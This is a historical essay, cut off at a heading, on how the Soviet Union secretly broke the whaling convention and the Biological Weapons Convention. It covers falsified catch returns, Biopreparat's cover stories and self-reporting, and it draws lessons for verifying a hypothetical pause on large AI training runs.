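# Secret cheating on restraint agreements: the Soviet biological weapons programme, falsified whale catches, and deferring AI decisions

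## The two treaties and what it means to break one in secret

In a restraint agreement, each party gives up something it could do, on condition that the others do the same. Familiar examples are treaties that cap a catch or ban a weapon. The Soviet Union joined two such treaties after the Second World War and broke both on a large scale for many years, while its representatives claimed it was complying.

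One of the two treaties was the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), which fifteen governments, including the Soviet government, signed in Washington on 2 December 1946. It took effect on 10 November 1948, and from that year on Soviet fleets hunted with little regard for its limits and sent false catch figures abroad. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), from once-secret industry reports and other records, that the fleets killed about 534,000 whales and left almost 180,000 of them out of the official returns. The large illegal catches ended in 1972, when international observers went aboard, and the deception became public in 1994.

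The other treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a paper he submitted to the US Congress, reports that the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. He counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and dates the breach from 1975, when the treaty became binding. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind that any nation has undertaken. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted under American pressure that the programme had existed and had continued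 until March of that year.

### The whaling rules and who counted the whales

The main text of the whaling convention sets up the institutions and procedures, and an annex called the Schedule contains the hunting rules. The International Whaling Commission, in which every member government has one seat and one vote, can change the Schedule without reopening the main text. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of those voting, and changes to the Schedule need three quarters.

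The original Schedule limited when and where whalers could hunt and which whales they could kill. Factory ships, which process whales at sea, could take baleen whales (filter feeders such as blue and fin whales) south of 40° South only between 15 December and 1 April, and could not take them at all in large parts of the other oceans. Nobody could kill gray or right whales except to supply aboriginal communities, and nobody could kill calves or the females accompanying them. Minimum lengths protected the young of species that could still be hunted. A blue whale had to be at least 70 feet long and a sperm whale at least 35 feet.

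A catch limit also applied in the Antarctic, where most of the factory fleets worked. A single limit covered all nations together, because Article V forbade the Commission to give quotas to particular ships or groups of ships. Each fleet therefore had a reason to kill quickly before its rivals used up the total, and Commission members came to call the result "the Whaling Olympics".

The limit stood at 16,000 Blue Whale Units a season. The unit dates from 1931, when its purpose was to hold down the output of whale oil, and it treats whales as quantities of oil. One blue whale counts as much as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. For a mixed catch the sum is

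units = blue + fin ÷ 2 + humpback ÷ 2.5 + sei ÷ 6.

The table gives the minimum length for each species under the original Schedule, and the number of whales the whole limit would have allowed if the fleets had caught only that species.

| Species | Whales per unit | Whales in 16,000 units | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 16,000 | 70 feet |
| Fin | 2 | 32,000 | 55 feet |
| Humpback | 2.5 | 40,000 | 35 feet |
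| Sei | 6 | 96,000 | 40 feet |

The humpback row is only a calculation. The original Schedule barred factory ships from taking humpbacks in those waters, and in 1949 the Commission opened a catch of 1,250.

The unit was seriously flawed as a conservation measure because it did not distinguish between plentiful and nearly exhausted species. Fleets could keep killing scarce blue whales as long as their total catch stayed within the limit. The Commission began to debate separate limits for each species in 1956, but adopted them only in 1971 for the North Pacific and 1972 for the Antarctic. Ivashchenko and Clapham recount that few whales were left by then. Sperm whales, which are toothed rather than baleen whales, never counted towards the unit.

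The convention gave the task of adding up the kills to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics at Sandefjord in Norway. Its yearbooks were older than the treaty; *International Whaling Statistics IV* covers the 1931–32 season. Within two days of the end of each week, every government with a fleet in the Antarctic had to report the number of units its ships had taken. If the running total put the fleets on course to reach the limit before 1 April, the Commission or a body it named worked out the closing date and gave at least two weeks' notice. Any catch after that date was illegal. Governments also had to supply a record of each whale, giving its species, sex and length and the date and approximate position of the kill. Because the closing date was based on the weekly reports, a government that hid part of its catch took more than it declared and also kept the season open longer than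 the true total allowed.

The Bureau of International Whaling Statistics compiled the catch reports it received. As late as 1982, the preface to its *International Whaling Statistics No. LXXXIX* described the data simply as based on reports sent to Sandefjord. Each factory ship carried at least two inspectors, but the government whose flag it flew appointed and paid them. The same government prosecuted offenders and told the Commission about the infractions its inspectors had found. To discourage gunners and crews from taking whales illegally, Article IX prohibited any bonus for those whales. The drafters made no comparable provision for a government that wanted the illegal whales itself.

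### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids

The weapons treaty is much shorter and sets no numerical limits on germs or toxins. In Article I, each party promises never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Article IV requires each party to prevent these activities anywhere under its control, and Article II requires it to destroy existing stocks or turn them to peaceful use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of these weapons.

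The prohibition covers germs and toxins only in types or quantities that have no justification for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. It also covers the weapons and equipment meant to deliver them. Under Article I, a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but may not grow it by the tonne to fill bombs. Many cases fall between these two, and the treaty leaves each state to judge how much is too much. Such work is called dual-use because the same fermenters, strains and staff can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. The treaty also does not mention research, which gave states still more latitude. Leitenberg writes that a British draft had banned it, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped that clause and the provisions for on-site checks when they negotiated the final wording.

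A government that suspected another of a breach could only hold talks and then appeal to the UN Security Council. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide by the UN's disarmament office, summarises the two relevant articles. Article V obliges the parties to consult one another and cooperate over any problem in applying the treaty. Article VI lets a party ask the Security Council to investigate an alleged breach and binds all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The Council has no duty to start one, however, and its five permanent members hold a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the five. The UN Charter says that a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. On one legal reading, that rule would cover these complaints, but the Council has ignored it for most of its history.

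No government used Article VI in this way until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Article VI does not explain how an investigation would work, according to Arms Control Today (2022). Russia's draft proposed a commission of all fifteen Council members, with about four weeks to report. On 2 November the Council rejected it, with Russia and China in favour, the United States, Britain and France against, and ten members abstaining. Mexico abstained because, in its view, Russia had not supplied the evidence that Article VI requires, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022). Even an honest accuser may be unable to meet that requirement, because an investigation may be the only way to get good evidence of a well-hidden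 programme.

### Secret defection and the things it resembles

Secret defection means breaking a restraint agreement while claiming to keep it, in order to gain from the others' continued restraint. When the Soviet Union left protected whales out of a catch return, the other whaling nations set their own limits and expectations as if those whales were still in the sea.

The motive is the hardest part of this definition to establish from outside. Former whalers told Ivashchenko and Clapham that when scientists or crewmen asked about the illegal catch, officials answered that every other country cheated too, and that a whale spared by a Soviet ship would only make money for a capitalist one. A government that really believed this would have thought it was keeping up with its rivals, not exploiting anyone's restraint. The effect on the parties that did hold back was much the same whatever the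 motive.

Open withdrawal differs from secret cheating because the other parties know about it. The whaling convention let any government leave on 30 June of any year if it gave notice by 1 January. The others then had a month from receiving that notice to announce their own departure, so no government had to stay bound after a rival left. Norway and the Netherlands left for a time around 1960, in a quarrel over how to share out the catch. With no agreed limit in force, the whaling nations set their own, and the total for the 1959–60 season came to 15,512 units, above the earlier ceiling of 14,500. This was no better for the whales than cheating would have been, but every government could see what had happened and bargain over it, and both countries later came back. The Biological Weapons Convention also lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests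 at risk, but the Soviet Union did not withdraw from either treaty.

A party can also stay in the treaty and use a legal loophole. A government that objected to a change in the whaling Schedule within the set period, normally ninety days, was exempt from that change, while governments that did not object were bound by it. The Soviet Union objected to lower catch limits, to the protection of blue whales and, in 1982, to the moratorium on commercial whaling. Article VIII also let governments issue permits to kill whales for science outside all the limits. The Soviet Union took whales under such permits several times in the Antarctic, and none of the catches led to a publication. Both loopholes badly weakened the agreement, but their use was public, since every member was notified of an objection and a government had to report each permit at once.

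The line between open and secret defection blurs when a party openly invokes an exception but lies about its reason. Japan killed thousands of whales under scientific permits after 1987, and Ivashchenko and Clapham read a March 2014 judgment of the International Court of Justice as confirming that the aim was to get around the moratorium. Other governments at least knew about the killing. A state that makes anthrax for bombs in a plant it calls a vaccine factory is defecting secretly, because it uses the exception to hide the act itself.

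Honest error is also different from secret cheating. A gunner has to judge a moving whale's length from the deck of a catcher boat, and sometimes he shoots one that turns out to be a foot too short. The convention required each government to send the Commission full details of every infraction its inspectors reported, including any penalty, so an honest government's mistakes appeared in its own returns. Ivashchenko and Clapham likewise count a catch as illegal only if it broke a rule and the government either failed to report it or deliberately misreported it.

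That test works only if someone can compare the returns with what happened at sea. Verification means that parties check each other's compliance instead of trusting declarations. Self-reporting means that a party gives its own account of its compliance and no outsider checks it. Until 1972 the whaling regime relied on self-reporting at every step, from measuring whales on deck to the figures in Sandefjord, and it had no procedure for one member to report another's violations. The Biological Weapons Convention required even less, because its text did not oblige governments to declare their laboratories to one another. In January 1976 the heads of the US federal departments certified their compliance, but to their own president rather than to the other parties.

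### Agreements that only postpone

A deferral agreement is a restraint agreement that postpones a decision or step until a set date or until a condition is met. Suppose two governments agree that for eighteen months no company in either country will train an AI system with more than a stated amount of compute (the specialised chips and running time used in training). They want time to work out how to test larger systems before anyone builds one.

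The two Soviet cases are relevant to such an agreement because whaling fleets and vaccine plants, like data centres, could do forbidden work that looked from outside much like permitted work. In both cases the other parties relied largely on the Soviet government's word, and the government secretly cheated for decades.

The main limit of the comparison is time. The Biological Weapons Convention is of unlimited duration, and the whaling convention has no end date either, although its preamble refers to giving depleted species "an interval for recovery", which is a kind of deferral with no set length. The eighteen-month agreement would end, so someone who broke it would need to keep the secret for only eighteen months. The detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its exposure, was about 46 years for the whales and about 17 for the weapons, counting from that treaty's entry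 into force to Yeltsin's admission.

The fixed end date also changes what a cheat can gain. Everyone may take the step once the date arrives, so cheating gives a head start rather than a lasting monopoly, and the honest parties can refuse to renew if they have grown suspicious. The short term makes the agreement safer than either treaty was if the head start is worth little. But if a lead of eighteen months could settle the competition, the end date protects nobody, because the cheat would be exposed only after securing the gain.

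## How the Soviet Union ran a banned weapons programme behind a civilian one

When the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, the Soviet military had been working on germ weapons since a secret decree of 1928. By the late 1960s the work was going badly. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later joined the programme, claimed that it produced so little that the high command considered closing it. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) blames both the state of Soviet biology and generals who thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons pointless. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, had persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology. The Soviet Union would have lost fairly little by giving up biological weapons at that point, but its leaders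 enlarged the programme instead.

### The decision of 1971

Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the programme with Leitenberg, traces the expansion that the Central Committee approved at the end of 1971 to an alliance between Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist, and Yefim Smirnov, a general. Ovchinnikov was in his thirties and had just become a full member of the Academy of Sciences. He became one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and also advised the Military Industrial Commission (VPK), which oversaw the development of all Soviet weapons. Smirnov was an army doctor who had run the existing germ weapons programme for the General Staff since the 1950s.

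Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, arguing that national defence required biological weapons based on the new biotechnology. He reportedly modelled his memorandum on one from 1938, in which a physicist urged Stalin to build nuclear weapons in secret cities. According to Leitenberg's lecture slides for CISSM, the security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, three other leading scientists joined him in the appeal. The evidence for this account is thin, because Russia still keeps the papers secret. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes before he defected, described the memorandum to Western officials and researchers, but he knew its contents only from friends at the Academy.

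Ovchinnikov needed Smirnov because Leonid Brezhnev, the party's General Secretary, disliked military questions and left them to the Ministry of Defence. Some officials there wanted to be rid of the germ programme, and Smirnov could answer them with the warning that Americans might turn genetic engineering into weapons. Zilinskas concludes that the General Staff made the real decision. Once Brezhnev approved it, officials carried it out without asking why, as they did with anything they knew he favoured. Zilinskas also thinks that the planners probably kept the VPK out of the original decision, although it later became crucial to the programme. In the CISSM slides, Leitenberg insists that the VPK must have had a role from the start, but he cannot show what it was.

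Ken Alibek dates the decision later. As Colonel Kanatjan Alibekov, he was first deputy chief of the programme's civilian arm from 1988 until he left for the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard*, Alibek and Handelman (1999) write that Ovchinnikov approached the Ministry of Defence in 1972 and that Brezhnev launched the programme by secret decree in 1973. If that were right, the Soviet government would have decided to break the treaty after signing it, whereas the 1971 date puts the decision before the signing.

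The earlier date has better support. Alibek was still a student in 1973 and learned of these events second-hand. Zilinskas cites a top-secret edict of 1971, though he says the decision may have been made as early as 1969. He also quotes a later director of Ovchinnikov's institute, who listed joint decrees of the party and government from 1973, 1981 and 1985 as the basis for the work. Alibek's decree may therefore be genuine but have carried out an earlier decision. Either way, the decision came well before the treaty became binding.

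### A civilian agency that answered to the army

The 1971 edict ordered the creation of a new agency, Biopreparat, whose name means "biological preparation". Accounts differ on when it began. Alibek and Handelman give 1973, the year of the Brezhnev decree. Glavmikrobioprom, the government's main administration for the microbiological industry, issued the formal order, dated 24 April 1974, and Biopreparat took over several existing plants that June. Rimmington, in *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction*, draws on official Biopreparat documents in the Russian state archives, which are better evidence for a date than a memoir. The agency legally began in 1974, though its founders may have been at work the year before.

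Biopreparat was officially a civilian body concerned with medicines and vaccines, but it answered to the General Staff's 15th Directorate. The military set up the directorate to run the enlarged programme, and Smirnov led it until he retired in 1985. Biopreparat supplied most of the scientists, while the army ordered and received the weapons. Alibek's colleagues called the Ministry of Defence "the Customer".

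Three ministries ran facilities of their own alongside Biopreparat. The table gives the main sites listed in the CISSM slides.

| Owner | Main sites | Part in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Kirov, Zagorsk, Sverdlovsk and an island test range in the Aral Sea | Military research, production and testing |
| Biopreparat | Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad, Lyubuchany, Stepnogorsk and about 40 others | Research, development, production and reserve plants |
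| Ministry of Agriculture | Vladimir, Pokrov, Otar, Golitsino, Tashkent | Weapons against livestock and crops |
| Ministry of Health | The anti-plague institutes and two of the ministry's directorates | Research |

Several institutes of the Academy of Sciences and a branch of the chemical industry also contributed. Work could move between the military and civilian sides. After the army's plant at Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax in 1979, the authorities closed it and shifted its production to Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

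Counts of the sites differ. Leitenberg's figure of 40 to 50 covers all four owners, but his CISSM slides give about 45 for Biopreparat alone. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly fifty others under civilian cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* counts about fifty centres that gave "either all or part" of their work to the programme. Much of the difference probably comes from sites that were only partly involved, since a factory that mostly made vaccines may appear in one list and not in another.

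Most staff estimates go back to Alibek. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, Alibek (1999) told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, more than half of the programme. His book *Biohazard* gives a total of over 60,000 staff for the late 1980s, with some 30,000 in Biopreparat. Other estimates for the agency run as high as 40,000. Alibek's two figures agree, but they come from the same man and include thousands of people who made ordinary medicines or knew nothing of weapons.

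Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight plants that were kept mainly in reserve for war. Together they could have begun producing agents by the thousands of tons within a year of receiving the order. The idea predated the treaty. In the late 1950s, under Nikita Khrushchev, planners had built civilian factories at Berdsk and Omutninsk that could switch to military production in an emergency, and Biopreparat inherited both in 1974. Reserve plants made the programme easier to hide, because they could spend years making permitted goods and do little that openly broke the treaty. Omutninsk officially made pesticides and other farm chemicals.

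### Cover stories for different audiences

Biopreparat did real civilian work, which made it good cover. The Soviet Union already had a large industry using microbes to make drugs, food supplements and animal feed, so new biological factories did not look odd. A 1974 government edict on speeding up biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry also provided an innocent reason for new laboratories.

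According to the CISSM slides, 15 per cent of an institute's work was civilian, done as cover. Alibek estimated that supervising vaccines and antibiotics made up almost half of Biopreparat's official functions. Both figures may be right, since the first covers weapons institutes and the second covers the whole agency. By the late 1980s Biopreparat controlled much of the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics.

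The civilian side got less care. Alibek and Handelman describe a vaccine laboratory in Tbilisi where some equipment was more than forty years old and local hospitals were sending back unsterile vials. In 1990, the general who handled Biopreparat's money at the state planning agency had funds left over and pressed Alibek to spend them. When Alibek suggested civilian medical projects, the general told him he would never get any money for such ideas.

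The authorities hid the institutes' work behind two cover stories, which they called "legends". They told the local population and most outsiders the open legend, that an institute did civilian work. They told staff who saw more than that the closed legend, that the institute secretly worked on defence against germ attack. Only people with the highest clearance, known as F, officially knew that the work was for attack. At Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo, 30 out of 4,200 people held F clearance.

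The closed legend was the cleverer of the two because it explained the secrecy. Someone who noticed the fences and the officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, would not have believed that the place only made vaccines, but could believe that it was preparing defences and had to keep them from the enemy. The treaty allowed defensive work, so staff who believed the story had no reason to think they were breaking the law. The Soviet government later told a version of the story abroad.

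Probably few people believed either story. Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, said only an infant could have failed to see what the work was for. The clearances may still have worked, because a technician who guessed the truth could have told a foreign government very little about what the programme had made or who had ordered it, and that government would have needed to prove both.

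### Rules that kept people apart

Alibek's recruitment shows how the secrecy rules applied to a newcomer. In 1975 a man in civilian clothes came to his medical institute and offered him work connected with biological defence, for an organisation attached to the Council of Ministers. He told Alibek not to mention the conversation even to his parents. Alibek expected to be sent to Moscow, but his letter of assignment gave only a post office box number, which turned out to be in Omutninsk. The whole network used box numbers as addresses. His commanding officer reprimanded him for arriving in uniform, because the compound, with its school and dormitories, was supposed to pass for an ordinary enterprise, and the guards at the gate did not wear uniforms. Later he carried two internal passports, only one of which showed his military rank.

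At Omutninsk, Alibek signed a pledge of silence and had a five-minute interview with a KGB officer. The officer raised the treaty himself, saying that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed an agreement forbidding biological weapons and that the Americans were lying. Alibek recalls that no official ever raised an ethical question with him again.

Scientists in the Ministry of Defence's institutes learned about the treaty in similar terms, according to the CISSM slides, while Biopreparat's scientists later said that nobody had told them of it. The two accounts are consistent if the KGB briefed Alibek as an army officer but did not brief his civilian colleagues. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported in 1975 that the treaty had come into force but did not print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which requires the destruction of stocks.

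Each institute had two KGB departments, which controlled security, documents and communications. The state planning agency also had a special department for the programme, and a general ran its budget because the planners thought it too secret for ordinary civilian officials. According to Alibek and Handelman, spending on biological weapons development was nearly a billion dollars in 1990.

Even the General Staff knew little about the programme. Zilinskas writes that biological weapons had a higher classification than nuclear ones, because the treaty was about to make them illegal and the government could not acknowledge them. He points to a large set of interviews that American researchers held with senior Soviet military planners between 1990 and 1993. The two resulting volumes cover nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons at length, but the word "biological" does not appear in either.

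### Denials drafted by the violators

When the Soviet government ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons. In the later 1980s it declared to the other parties that it had only a defensive programme. The Foreign Ministry delivered such statements, but the people who ran the weapons programme supplied the contents.

An episode in the spring of 1990 illustrates this arrangement. Britain and the United States had privately accused Moscow of a breach, and the VPK and Biopreparat drafted the reply. Alibek took it to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov said he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and added, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Alibek agreed, and in his memoir he calls the text "a lie from beginning to end".

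Karpov could do little about it. Central Committee papers from January 1990, cited in the CISSM slides, had put his ministry at odds with Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, and the Foreign Ministry backed down. The diplomats who had to vouch for Soviet compliance could not inspect the institutes or write the answers. Other governments were relying on Soviet self-reporting that the Soviet Foreign Ministry itself could not independently check.

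### Who knew at the top

The best evidence about the leadership comes from Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, which researchers obtained in 2006. Many of them had belonged to Vitaly Kataev, a deputy to Lev Zaikov, the Central Committee secretary for the defence industry. In these papers, officials call biological weapons "Special Problems".

By November 1986 the Politburo, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the General Secretary since 1985, was discussing how to prepare the biological weapons programme for foreign visitors. Soviet diplomats were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and the leadership expected foreigners to start visiting military sites as a result. The Politburo worked out a schedule of about eighteen months for destroying the stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons. It meant to keep the rest of the programme, and research carried on. The plan would have removed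 the evidence a visitor could most easily recognise, but the country would still have been violating the ban on biological weapons.

The Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat delayed this plan by obtaining repeated extensions, and Leitenberg concludes that destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. According to the CISSM slides, production continued in the meantime, and officials expected it to last until mid-1991.

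In May 1990 Zaikov sent Gorbachev a three-page memorandum describing the programme. He mixed in some false information and added that the United States was running such a programme too. Only four people were supposed to "know everything": Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. Leitenberg presumes that the VPK knew as well. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, was not among the four, although he had to answer American questions on the subject.

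Those four cannot all have known everything, because military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. But Leitenberg regards the papers as absolute proof that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive programme, and says Gorbachev repeatedly denied it to foreign leaders.

Officials who knew about the programme could not always stop it. After Pasechnik defected in October 1989, Kryuchkov recommended to Gorbachev that the government scrap the production lines, because the secret was out and cutting back might force the Americans to open their own sites. Alibek agreed, partly because the strains in storage would have let Biopreparat return to full capacity within three or four months. He and a KGB colleague took the idea to Valery Bykov, the minister of medical industry, who dismissed it, saying "It will never happen." Alibek is the only source for this account, and he had reason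 to present himself as an early doubter. But it fits the Politburo papers, which show that the ministries and agencies running the weapons were able to delay the schedule for years.

### Why they did it

Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed said that Ovchinnikov won the political and military support for the expansion. Several added that weapons did not interest him. He wanted money and influence for modern biology, and defence had the money. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would turn down ten new drugs but give full support to one weapon. The quotation may be apocryphal, but it fits his career, since he went on to found a field of research that the country had recently outlawed.

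Ovchinnikov's motive does not explain why the Politburo and the generals agreed. In the CISSM slides, Leitenberg says the end of the American programme gave the Soviet Union a chance to gain a one-sided advantage, and he cites Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, on the attitude of the foreign and defence ministries. On this account, the leaders acted out of cynicism. Zilinskas adds a remark attributed to Brezhnev at a 1971 Politburo meeting, that the party needed Western credit and technology for a while but would keep up its military programmes and return to a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s. Zilinskas also thinks the good odds of keeping the work secret helped persuade the leadership.

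Such a motive would make the programme a plain case of secret defection. One difficulty with this explanation is that a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. By hiding the programme, the Soviet Union gave up deterrence and could hope only for surprise in an actual war.

Soviet officials may instead have believed that the Americans were cheating. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation under the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons buildings that were being converted to cancer research, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas argues that senior intelligence officers must have known that the American programme was over, but may not have passed this on. The GRU, the military intelligence service, regularly exaggerated American capabilities, and the General Staff used its figures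 to win funds for new weapons. People outside the intelligence services would have found it hard to dispute a false report of an American germ programme.

Alibek sincerely believed that the United States must have an active biological weapons programme, as his superiors had told him in 1975. In 1990, looking for material for the reply to the British and Americans, he asked a KGB general and a GRU general for the locations, commanders and test records of American facilities built in the previous twenty years. A few weeks later they offered him Plum Island, an animal quarantine centre, and a site in Illinois that he knew the Americans had abandoned in the 1950s. He could have found most of this in published sources. He writes that he was shaken. In fifteen years, nobody had shown him any evidence of an American programme.

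The United States had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret offensive programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

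Accounts differ on whether the operation had any effect. Leitenberg concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision. He found no trace of it in the Central Committee papers or in any version he had heard of the 1971 memorandum, and none of the former officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of it. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of his book with Zilinskas is less definite. According to the summary, the operation "may have reinforced" an existing belief that the Americans had never stopped, and that belief gave the Soviet programme some impetus.

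The papers do not mention the operation, but this is weak evidence that it had no influence, because they begin in 1986, fifteen years after the decision. Leitenberg's interviews are stronger evidence, though an agent's report would have reached very few people. The false messages also went out between late 1969 and mid-1971, almost exactly when the Soviet leadership was deciding. The operation was probably not necessary to the decision, because Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons and the GRU exaggerated threats without help. It may still have made their case easier to win.

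### What the cheating achieved by 1990

By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems and shown that they worked. Zaikov's memorandum to Gorbachev gives 12 for 1985. Zilinskas lists 15 agents for the expanded programme as a whole. Seven were already in the arsenal before 1972 and four more cause livestock diseases, so the list adds only four human diseases.

The expansion was meant to create better weapons through genetic engineering. Scientists did produce altered strains, and the CISSM slides describe some as tested and ready by 1990, but none reached the stockpile. The Ministry of Defence had never been enthusiastic about the new approach and had partly continued with its old methods. Pasechnik defected and the Soviet state began breaking up before the ministry could adopt the new strains.

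In Alibek's grander account, the programme succeeded beyond the Kremlin's hopes and could threaten American cities. He describes a 1988 meeting at army headquarters where officers asked him to help plan for loading anthrax onto the SS-18, the largest Soviet intercontinental missile. Leitenberg denies that such a weapon existed. According to the CISSM slides, Alibek did not mention the weapon when American officials debriefed him, and American intelligence does not believe it existed. Work on a version of the SS-18 for this purpose had begun in the 1970s and stalled. The meeting may still have taken place, since the officers could have been planning for a weapon they did not yet have.

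Alibek has made other doubtful claims about military matters. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported his conclusion that the Soviet army had used tularemia (rabbit fever) against German troops in the Second World War. In his slides, Leitenberg calls the allegation that it did so at Stalingrad in 1942 spurious. Alibek is more reliable on Biopreparat's offices, budgets and security rules, which he saw every day, than on weapons that other departments deployed. He admits that his agency paid little attention to deployment.

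Apart from the missile, the Soviet Union could deliver biological weapons only from medium-range aircraft, which could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. Leitenberg infers that the targets must have been Europe, NATO forces in and around it, and China. When he and Zilinskas asked former scientists about targets, many named China, though none of them had a clearance high enough to have seen a war plan. Leitenberg suspects that there may have been no coherent plan, and that officials with enormous laboratories and reserve capacity, and nobody to overrule them, had simply kept building.

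## How Soviet whaling fleets hid a third of their catch

Unlike the weapons institutes, which could hide their purpose from many of their staff, a whaling fleet could not hide its illegal catch from its crew. The *Sovetskaya Rossiya*, one of the two largest factory ships ever built, carried about 560 people, and its catcher boats brought the fleet's total to more than a thousand. Anyone on deck could see protected whales and calves come up the slipway. The Soviet government kept the secret by controlling the paperwork and what the crew told foreigners, and it paid the crew well to keep killing whales.

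### Bonuses by the ton

Whaling, like every Soviet industry, worked to plan targets. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up the plans, and the fisheries ministry gave each fleet its share. In *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (2011), Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell reconstructed the system from formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and scientists. Each fleet had monthly, yearly and five-year targets. Everyone aboard earned a bonus of 25 per cent of salary if the fleet met its target, and 60 per cent if it beat the target by a fifth. The ministry calculated these bonuses monthly and paid another for the whole season, so crews still had an incentive to catch more whales after a very good month.

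Basic pay was already high, and it doubled once the factory ship was south of 40° South. The crew also ate free for the seven or eight months of a voyage. Many people wanted these jobs, and workers with poor ratings were not rehired the next season. Captains who fell behind risked demotion. When one North Pacific fleet missed a monthly target in 1965, its managers blamed poor coordination between a catcher's captain and his harpooner and named both men.

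The ministry often set the next year's target at the current year's output. Suppose a fleet beats its target by 10 per cent every season and the ministry always does this. After *n* seasons,

target = first target × 1.1ⁿ.

After five seasons the target is 61 per cent higher than the first one (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), so the crew has to kill many more whales to earn the same 25 per cent bonus. A crew that beat its target by a fifth each season, to earn the larger bonus, would by then face a target almost two and a half times the original.

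Real targets rose less regularly. In 1961–62 the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* produced about 141,900 tons against a target of 128,500. The ministry set the next target at 138,150 tons, a little below that output, and the fleet beat it by 11.5 per cent. Few fleets reached the 60 per cent bonus for a whole year. In the reports examined for their 2011 study, Ivashchenko and colleagues found one that did, the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet in the North Pacific, which reached 121 per cent of its target in 1967. Ivashchenko and Clapham later added a second, the *Sovetskaya Rossiya*, which reached 136 per cent in the 1966–67 season.

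The ministry could raise the next year's target after a large catch, so crews had a reason to hold back. In the 1970s some whalers tried to limit what they reported for this reason, but in the early 1960s the pressures to catch more were stronger. Fleets, catcher boats and the two shifts that cut up the whales all competed against their counterparts, and managers rewarded the winners with money and honours. Crews also pledged extra output on patriotic occasions. The crew of the *Slava*, the first Soviet factory ship in the Antarctic, named their fifth season there after Stalin and promised him about 500 tons of oil beyond their target.

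The plan's main measure of output was the raw weight of the whales killed, which officials estimated from the whales' lengths using a standard table. The ministry used this measure because it reviewed whaling together with fishing, where almost the whole animal becomes product. Whalers, however, threw much of the carcass overboard. Catchers sometimes towed whales so far that the carcasses arrived rotten, and the crew still measured them and added them to the total before throwing them back. The convention banned bonuses for illegal whales, but a right whale or an undersized sperm whale counted towards the Soviet total like any other.

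Outsiders struggled to see why the Soviet Union hunted whales. The whaling historians Tønnessen and Johnsen calculated that in the early 1960s it spent 2.4 times as much producing whale oil as it would have paid to buy it, but they were using the false catch figures. The industry's secret accounts show the large new fleets making a "profit" until the end of the 1960s, although Ivashchenko and Clapham doubt that this meant much in an economy where the state set the prices. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* contrasts the slaughter with crimes such as rhino horn smuggling, where the profit is obvious. The whalers themselves had a fairly ordinary motive, since a quarter of their salary depended on the slaughter.

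Alexander Ishkov, fisheries minister from 1940 to 1950 and again from 1954 to 1979, did the most to expand the fleets. Between 1959 and 1963 the Soviet Union added five factory fleets to the two it had. It had promised to take only a fifth of the Antarctic catch, which two fleets could easily have caught, but by 1961–62 it had four there. The ministry then had to find work for all of them. Ishkov also served for a time as Soviet commissioner to the International Whaling Commission, so he was pressing the fleets for larger catches while answering to the other governments for Soviet restraint.

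### Orders to obey and orders to meet the plan

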